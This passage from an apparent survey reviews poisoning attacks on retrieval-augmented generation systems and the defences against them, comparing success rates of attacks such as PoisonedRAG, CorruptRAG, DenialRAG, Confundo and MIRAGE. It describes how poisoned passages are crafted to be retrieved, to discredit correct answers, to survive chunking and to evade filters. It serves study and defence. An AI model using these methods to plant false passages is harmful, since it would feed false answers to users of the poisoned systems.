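RAGuard's results worsened the most. Its similarity test depends on passages being unusually close to the question, and a copied question brings them closer. The copy also makes the first half of a short passage different from the second. The experiment doesn't show which of these two effects mattered more.

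TrustRAG and RAGDefender, another clustering defence, lost much less. They rely on similarity between passages, and five passages that make the same claim remain similar without a shared opening. Kumar and Sahaym point out that this similarity also comes from how PoisonedRAG builds its passages. The experiment removed only the shared opening, so it doesn't show how well the clustering defences would work against five passages that differed more.

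### How a ranking can survive while a threshold fails

AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, while a filter's decisions depend on whether each score is above or below a threshold. Suppose a detector gives clean passages scores between 0.02 and 0.10 and poisoned ones a score of 0.97. With a threshold of 0.5, the filter makes no mistakes. If an attacker changes the poisoned passages so that they score 0.20, they still score higher than every clean passage and the AUROC is still 1, but the filter misses all the poisoned passages. A threshold of 0.15 would catch them again.

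Something similar happened to Kumar and Sahaym's own classifier on the medical collection. It had learned to treat short length as one sign of poisoning. When they padded the poisoned passages to normal length with shuffled words, its miss rate rose from 0% to 98.6% because its threshold no longer suited the new scores. Its ranking of passages was still useful, with AUROC falling only from 1.000 to 0.953. With a threshold chosen to flag 5% of clean passages, it would have missed 32.1% of the poisoned ones.

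This failure was partly specific to the classifier. When the pair retrained it without information about length, it missed only 2.6% of the padded passages. A classifier built from decision trees, using all the same information, missed none.

RAGuard's failure after the question was deleted was more serious, because it also stopped reliably ranking most poisoned passages above clean ones, which moving the threshold can't fix. Even with a threshold that flagged 5% of clean passages, its miss rate would have risen from 21.6% to 79.6%.

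As with the perplexity filter, a detector with a good AUROC can be of little use from the start. On Natural Questions, the detector that only counts words had an AUROC of 0.806 because most clean texts are longer than the poisoned passages. But at a false-positive rate of 5%, it caught none of the poisoned passages, because the shortest 5% of clean texts were even shorter.

### Why retrieval was 93% in one test and 48% in another

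The 93% seems to contradict PoisonedRAG's own baseline without the question, whose F1 of 0.48 on Natural Questions means that only 48% of the poisoned passages reached the top five. Both figures are shares of poisoned passages retrieved, but under very different conditions:

| | PoisonedRAG baseline | Prefix-removal test |
|---|---|---|
| Retriever | Contriever | MiniLM |
| Texts in the collection | 2,681,468 | 24,295 |
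| Passages retrieved | 5 | 10 |
| Poisoned passages retrieved | 48% | 93% |

The larger collection has about 110 times as many texts, so a poisoned passage competes with far more of them. The number of passages retrieved also matters. If four poisoned passages already rank highly, one better genuine passage can push the fifth out of the top five, but it takes six to push it out of the top ten.

Kumar and Sahaym also used Contriever to rank the same passages against the clean results that Zou's team released. The top five then held an average of 4.79 poisoned passages with the question and 2.40 without it. The second average is 48% of the five, which matches the original baseline. The 93% is therefore fair for the small test collection, but it overstates how well the passages would do in a collection of millions.

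When the attacker left out the question, the average number of poisoned passages in Contriever's top five that got past TrustRAG's first stage rose from 0.05 to 0.36 per question. The number that got past RAGDefender fell from 1.37 to 0.97, because Contriever had retrieved far fewer of them. Copying the question into a passage makes it easier to retrieve but also easier to detect, and which effect is larger depends on the defence.

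### How far to trust the preprint

*Ranking Is Not Deciding* does not appear to have passed peer review. A conference rejected an earlier version, and Kumar and Sahaym have withdrawn all of that version's numerical results. They also report that an error in a later draft had made one of the defences block most clean text.

Kumar and Sahaym reconstructed most of the defences in their experiment themselves, including RAGuard. Their version of RAGuard missed 19.1% of passages even with the question in place, compared with the 3.8% that Cheng and colleagues reported. The difference may come from the attacks, since Kumar and Sahaym used readable openings and Cheng and colleagues concentrated on white-box ones, or from the reconstruction. The figures for TrustRAG's first stage and RAGDefender are more reliable, because Kumar and Sahaym also ran the released code for both and got broadly similar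 results.

The experiment is also small, with 40 questions per condition, one main retriever and four collections. Only the Natural Questions test used poisoned text that the attack's creators had written. Kumar and Sahaym's two measures of a test's obvious traces helped explain which collections made detection easy, but for individual combinations of attack, defence and collection, they gave the wrong direction in 40 of 90 cases.

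One table in the preprint also appears to contradict the main result. For passages labelled as having no copied question, it lists a RAGuard miss rate of 16.2% and a retrieval rate of 99%, compared with 76.3% and 93% in the main experiment. For RAGuard and most of the other defences, the table's figures are close to the main experiment's results with the question in place. The most likely explanation is a wrong label, but until the discrepancy is corrected or explained, the size of RAGuard's decline is less certain than the main table suggests.

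Two other evaluations in the survey give the general finding some support. They also removed the question, and the filter largely stopped working in both. Neither measured false positives, so they can't show whether a different threshold would have helped.

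## Whether fluent passages still work in realistic systems

Black-box PoisonedRAG, which puts a copy of the question in front of a false statement, succeeded on 97% of Natural Questions targets in its original test. The attacker had four advantages in that test: the user typed exactly the question the attacker had prepared for, five poisoned passages could fill all five retrieved results, the system indexed each passage as a separate text, and no filter was running. A real system may give the attacker none of these advantages, and researchers have since tested attacks without one or more of them.

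### Genuine passages in the same context

*CPA-RAG*'s success rate with Contriever and GPT-4o fell from 92% to 81% when the system retrieved ten passages, at least five of them genuine, instead of five. The rate probably fell because the retrieved passages then contained two conflicting answers, and the model sometimes output the correct one.

A genuine passage helps only if it contains the answer, though. A passage about Port Ellery's fish market doesn't contradict the claim that the lighthouse opened in 1991. In *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, for most of the targeted Natural Questions queries, only one of the top five passages retrieved without an attack contained the right answer. Retrieving more passages added mostly irrelevant text, and most of the attacks remained effective.

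The benchmark's team then made the competition harder by having GPT-4o-mini write texts that supported the right answer and adding either five or 30 of them to the collection for each target question. The table gives the answer success rate on Natural Questions, with F1 in brackets.

| Attack | Original collection | Five texts added | 30 texts added |
|---|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG, black-box | 62% (0.96) | 11% (0.48) | 3% (0.19) |
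| PoisonedRAG, white-box | 64% (0.96) | 15% (0.53) | 5% (0.24) |
| AGGD | 51% (0.78) | 4% (0.20) | 0% (0.07) |

Worse retrieval explains only part of the fall. With five texts added, black-box PoisonedRAG still filled an average of 2.4 of the top five places. In Zou and colleagues' own test, two poisoned passages out of five produced a 76% success rate, but the other three probably often lacked the right answer. The tests also used different models. This must explain some of the gap, because the benchmark's success rate was only 62% even when poisoned passages filled nearly all of the top five places.

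The added texts were unusually strong competitors because each opened with a copy of the target question. Ordinary documents on the same subject would probably displace fewer poisoned passages. Still, the results suggest that attacks would work best against facts that few documents state.

### One poisoned passage

An attacker who can edit only one web page may not be able to add five passages. In *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) reran black-box PoisonedRAG with one passage per question. The attack succeeded on only 52% to 69% of Natural Questions targets, depending on the answering model. Contriever still retrieved the passage for 99% of the targets, so almost all of the failures came after retrieval.

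The team's own attack, CorruptRAG, tries to discredit the genuine passages. Its passage mentions the right answer, dismisses it as outdated, and presents the attacker's answer as the current one. One version fills in a fixed template, and the other has a language model rewrite the result as ordinary prose. Both open with a copy of the question. These are the answer success rates on Natural Questions with one poisoned passage:

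| Answering model | PoisonedRAG, black-box | CorruptRAG, template | CorruptRAG, rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 54% | 90% | 94% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 69% | 97% | 95% |
| GPT-4o | 52% | 89% | 85% |
| GPT-4-turbo | 58% | 94% | 93% |

On HotpotQA and MS MARCO, CorruptRAG succeeded on 84% to 98% of targets. It worked on all four models, but they are all old now. A token-optimised passage built with Zhong and colleagues' method was again retrieved in the top five almost every time, but it produced the attacker's answer for no more than 10% of questions.

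Rewriting the template as prose made little difference in this test, but a large one in the benchmark's expanded collections. With five correct texts added per question, the template version's success rate on Natural Questions fell from 89% to 14%, while the rewritten version's fell from 88% to 50%. With 30 texts added, the rates were 0% and 20%. These results show that the rewritten version held up, although the benchmark's summary says the template version did. With five texts added, the template version's F1 was 0.07, compared with 0.40 for the rewritten version, so the template passages rarely reached the model. Perhaps the template's stock phrases, which are unrelated to the subject, moved its vector away from the question's.

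The team must have added several poisoned passages per question, rather than one, to get these benchmark figures. CorruptRAG's F1 on the original collection was as high as 0.95, and F1 can't exceed 0.33 when only one of the top five retrieved passages is poisoned.

Zhang, Chen and colleagues also tested a defence that adds correct texts, and the attack did much better in their tests. The template version still succeeded on 80% of Natural Questions targets and the rewritten version on 81%, while PoisonedRAG fell from 69% to 14%. The retriever may have found one team's added texts more easily than the other's.

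Zhurekbay, Liu and Li (2026) take the same idea further in *DenialRAG*. Their passage of at most 100 words names the right answer, denies it outright, and explains why the attacker's answer should replace it. Earlier attacks mostly avoided mentioning the right answer, in case this led the model to draw on what it had learned in training. When the team removed parts of the passage in turn, removing the denial weakened the attack most.

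DenialRAG's success depended strongly on which model wrote the answers. Zhurekbay and colleagues tested it on eight models and three question sets. With Mistral-7B, a small open model, it beat four other single-passage attacks on all three sets, but with some other models a different attack did best. They suggest that stronger models may compare retrieved claims with their own knowledge more often. They measure success by string matching, which may overstate it for an attack that puts both answers in front of the model.

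An attacker using CorruptRAG or DenialRAG needs to know the correct answer as well as the question. This is fairly easy for public facts but could be harder for a private collection.

### Documents cut into chunks

Chunking can split a poisoned passage in a longer page. One chunk might then mention the Port Ellery lighthouse and its visitors, while the next contains the false date but too little about the lighthouse to rank highly.

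*Confundo* trains a small language model, Qwen3-0.6b, to write passages that still work when the question is reworded or the passage is split. The training rewards a draft if retrievers rank it highly, if it leads the system to give the attacker's answer, and if its perplexity is low. It also tests each draft with reworded questions, cuts it at a random point, and scores it by whichever piece works better, so the model learns to write text that is likely to leave at least one usable piece.

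In the main test, each document contained one poisoned text of at most 40 tokens. The system split documents into 128-token chunks and retrieved three. On questions about Harry Potter, with Llama3-8b as the answering model, *Confundo*'s attack succeeded on 88% of questions. AuthChain, the best of four earlier attacks, succeeded on 54%. AuthChain supports a false claim with invented authorities, and its passages averaged 115 words, compared with 31 for *Confundo*'s.

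Training the model without preparing it for chunking and rewording lowered the success rate from 88% to 59%, although the retriever still returned the text for 91% of questions. Leaving out the perplexity reward lowered the success rate to 72% and raised average perplexity from 13 to 64. More predictable wording therefore accompanied a higher success rate here, whereas in *SilentRetrieval* a stricter perplexity limit reduced retrieval.

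The average perplexity of 13 is below the 23 measured for the Harry Potter collection, but the published sample repeats the false answer in all three sentences. A repetition check might catch text like this that a perplexity filter would miss.

The test was also easier than a fully black-box one, because the target system's retriever was one of the three used in training. That may not matter much, since the poisoned texts reached the top results almost every time on three other retrieval systems, including BM25. Larger chunks slightly reduced the attack's success, presumably because the surrounding text diluted the short poisoned text more.

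### Reworded questions

The evidence on whether rewording the question weakens these attacks is mixed. In *Confundo*'s test, the new attack lost about 7% of its success when the question was reworded, and the earlier attacks lost 40% to 50%. Other teams found much smaller effects. In the benchmark, black-box PoisonedRAG succeeded on 62% of Natural Questions targets with or without rewording. In the single-passage tests by Zhang, Chen and colleagues, PoisonedRAG's success rate fell from 69% to 65%, and the rates for the two versions of CorruptRAG fell by five or six percentage points.

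The difference may come from how far each passage ranked above the retrieval cutoff. A short text that shares a chunk with unrelated material and has to reach the top three can lose its place after a small drop in similarity. A passage that opens with the target question and has its own chunk in the index can lose more similarity and still be retrieved. The teams may also have reworded their questions to different degrees.

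### Questions the attacker has to guess

An attacker who wants to change a fact usually won't know how people will ask about it. *MIRAGE* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2025) starts from a genuine document that states the fact. A language model invents questions that different kinds of searchers might ask, then works some of them into a false version of the document. It revises the text repeatedly, using stand-ins for the retriever and the answering model to judge each draft. The attacker never sees the real questions or the target system, but knows which fact to change.

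The team ran 1,000 trials on each of three collections of longer documents, adding one poisoned document per trial. Qwen3-Embedding-8B retrieved the documents and GPT-4o mini answered. For comparison, the team gave the earlier attacks the same invented questions, so PoisonedRAG had to open its passage with a guessed question.

The headline success rates count only trials in which the retriever returned the poisoned document. On BioASQ, a biomedical collection, the reported rate is 78.34%, which can't be a share of 1,000 trials but exactly matches 593 of the 757 in which the document was retrieved. Multiplying the two rates gives the overall success rate:

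| BioASQ | Top 5 | Top 10 | Top 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRAGE: retrieved | 75.7% | 85.9% | 95.1% |
| MIRAGE: success once retrieved | 78.3% | 68.1% | 62.8% |
| **MIRAGE: overall** | **59.3%** | **58.5%** | **59.7%** |
| PoisonedRAG: retrieved | 69.6% | 84.3% | 93.0% |
| PoisonedRAG: success once retrieved | 56.3% | 46.1% | 43.1% |
| **PoisonedRAG: overall** | **39.2%** | **38.9%** | **40.1%** |

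Whether retrieving more documents (a larger top-k) helps the defender depends on how well the poisoned documents already rank. A larger top-k made each retrieved poisoned document less persuasive but also let more of them in, and the two effects almost exactly cancelled out, although Chen and colleagues describe it as a defence that weakens every attack. *CPA-RAG*'s success fell with a larger top-k because its passages already filled most of the top five, so retrieving more could add little except genuine text.

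On the other two collections, MIRAGE's overall success rates were 95.5% for financial reports and 74.8% for news events, compared with 83.3% and 54.3% for PoisonedRAG. PoisonedRAG therefore worked fairly often by guessing the question and copying the guess into the passage, without MIRAGE's revisions.

Changing every fact in a document at once was much harder. When one poisoned document had to mislead users about any of the facts in the original, MIRAGE's overall success rate was 16% to 19%, and PoisonedRAG's was 9% to 17%.

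*Sweeping Promptable Spoofs under the DirtyRAG* (2026) presents another attack that doesn't need the user's question. It argues that earlier attacks are impractical because they require that question, and that a simple perplexity filter can detect their text with an AUROC of at least 0.9. The detection claim fits jumbled passages much better than those written by prompting a language model, such as PoisonedRAG's released passages, for which Kumar and Sahaym found a clearly lower AUROC.

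### Optimised and prompt-written attacks side by side

The benchmark compares 13 attacks under the same conditions. Seven of them try to make the system give a particular false answer, and the table shows the answer success rates for four of these. White-box PoisonedRAG and AGGD passages begin with optimised tokens, while the other two attacks use only ordinary prose.

| Question set | PoisonedRAG, white-box | AGGD | PoisonedRAG, black-box | CorruptRAG, rewritten |
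|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 64% | 51% | 62% | 88% |
| HotpotQA | 79% | 82% | 81% | 99% |
| MS MARCO | 78% | 63% | 81% | 96% |
| BoolQ | 68% | 68% | 65% | 91% |
| SQuAD | 89% | 91% | 91% | 96% |

The two versions of PoisonedRAG are within three points of each other on every set, so optimising the opening did not consistently help. The content of the false statement mattered more, since CorruptRAG did better than the other three attacks on all five sets.

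An attack's success also depends on which model writes the passage. The benchmark's main tests used GPT-4o-mini to save money. The estimated cost of black-box PoisonedRAG on Natural Questions was $10 with GPT-4o-mini, $96 with GPT-4.1 and $390 with GPT-4. Switching from GPT-4o-mini to GPT-4.1 raised that attack's success rate from 62% to 84%, so the main results may understate what an attacker with a better model could do.

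In tests pairing three writing models with four answering models, the black-box and white-box passages usually performed almost equally. When GPT-4 was the answering model, however, the black-box passages, which are fully readable, did better by 8 to 17 points. GPT-4 may have been less likely to rely on the white-box passages because they open with jumbled text.

Two optimised attacks in the benchmark, BadRAG and Phantom, make the system refuse questions that contain a trigger phrase. On Natural Questions, switching from the dot product to cosine similarity cut Phantom's success rate from 97% to 0% and BadRAG's from 81% to 35%. As with Zhong and colleagues' passages, this change can stop an optimised attack completely.

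### Newer language models

The benchmark also covered ten answering models, including GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 4 Scout. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was clearly the most resistant, especially to attacks that push a particular false answer, but all ten were substantially vulnerable. Newer models weren't always safer. With passages written by GPT-4, black-box PoisonedRAG succeeded on 85% of questions when GPT-4.1 answered and 80% when GPT-4 did.

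*Confundo*'s attack succeeded 86% to 92% of the time across several answering models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro. MIRAGE's succeeded 85.9% of the time against Gemini 2.5 Flash on BioASQ, counting only trials in which the poisoned document was retrieved. These models all date from 2025 or earlier, so the results may not hold for current ones.

### What defences cost

The benchmark includes a perplexity filter and four defences that change how the system uses its passages:

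- InstructRAG asks the model to explain how the passages support its answer and to rely on its own knowledge if they are unhelpful.
- AstuteRAG has the model write down what it already knows and combine that with the passages.
- RobustRAG gets an answer from each passage separately and looks for agreement.
- TrustRAG removes suspicious clusters of passages, then asks the model to use its own knowledge alongside the rest.

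The table shows how often the system gave the right answer and the attacker's answer on Natural Questions:

| Defence | PoisonedRAG, black-box: right / attacker's | CorruptRAG, rewritten: right / attacker's |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27% / 62% | 4% / 88% |
| Perplexity filter | 27% / 60% | 4% / 89% |
| InstructRAG | 39% / 57% | 37% / 62% |
| AstuteRAG | 39% / 58% | 23% / 69% |
| RobustRAG | 43% / 31% | 46% / 26% |
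| TrustRAG | 68% / 5% | 70% / 4% |

Only TrustRAG stopped nearly all of the attacks, but it also made the system less accurate. With no attack and no defence, the system answered 82% of these questions correctly. On HotpotQA, accuracy fell much further, from 92% in the unattacked system to 60% with TrustRAG under black-box PoisonedRAG. The attacker's answer appeared for only 6% of the HotpotQA questions, so TrustRAG itself probably caused most of the loss.

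The team's logs support this explanation. TrustRAG often deleted all of the top five passages, even when every one was genuine. The problem was worst in the expanded collections, where the added correct texts all opened with the same question and so probably looked like a cluster of poisoned passages.

Another option is to avoid retrieval when the model doesn't need it. FLARE, a form of RAG that retrieves only when the model is unsure of its answer, was among the most resistant systems the team tested. It offers less protection for recent or private facts, because the model is more likely to need retrieval for them.

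Asking a language model to spot poisoned documents reduces accuracy less but misses most fluent ones. Chen and colleagues tested GPT-4o mini on this task using BioASQ. It caught every document from DIGA, the genetic algorithm described earlier, and 86.4% of those from an adapted version of Zhong and colleagues' attack, without flagging any clean documents. But it caught only 2.6% of MIRAGE's documents and 1.1% of PoisonedRAG's.

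### From test collections to systems in use

Most of these teams built their own RAG systems and put the poisoned text straight into the collection. *CPA-RAG* also reported a successful attack on a commercial RAG system on BaiLian, Alibaba's platform for building applications with language models. Because customers of such a platform choose which documents to upload, a successful test there can show that the platform's processing doesn't stop a poisoned passage, but not that an outsider could get one into another customer's collection.

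In one test in *Confundo*, the team made a homepage for a fictitious academic and hid poisoned text in its code, where visitors wouldn't see it. The stated purpose was to stop others from using scraped pages in their own RAG systems. A system built on the page answered 40 questions about the academic correctly before the change, but only two of them afterwards.

The poisoned text therefore survived both scraping and chunking. But no other page described this person, so the poison had no competing sources. A scraper that kept only visible text would presumably have removed the poison. The test also didn't involve a public assistant that chooses among millions of pages. None of these experiments shows anyone changing a public assistant's answers by planting text on the open web.
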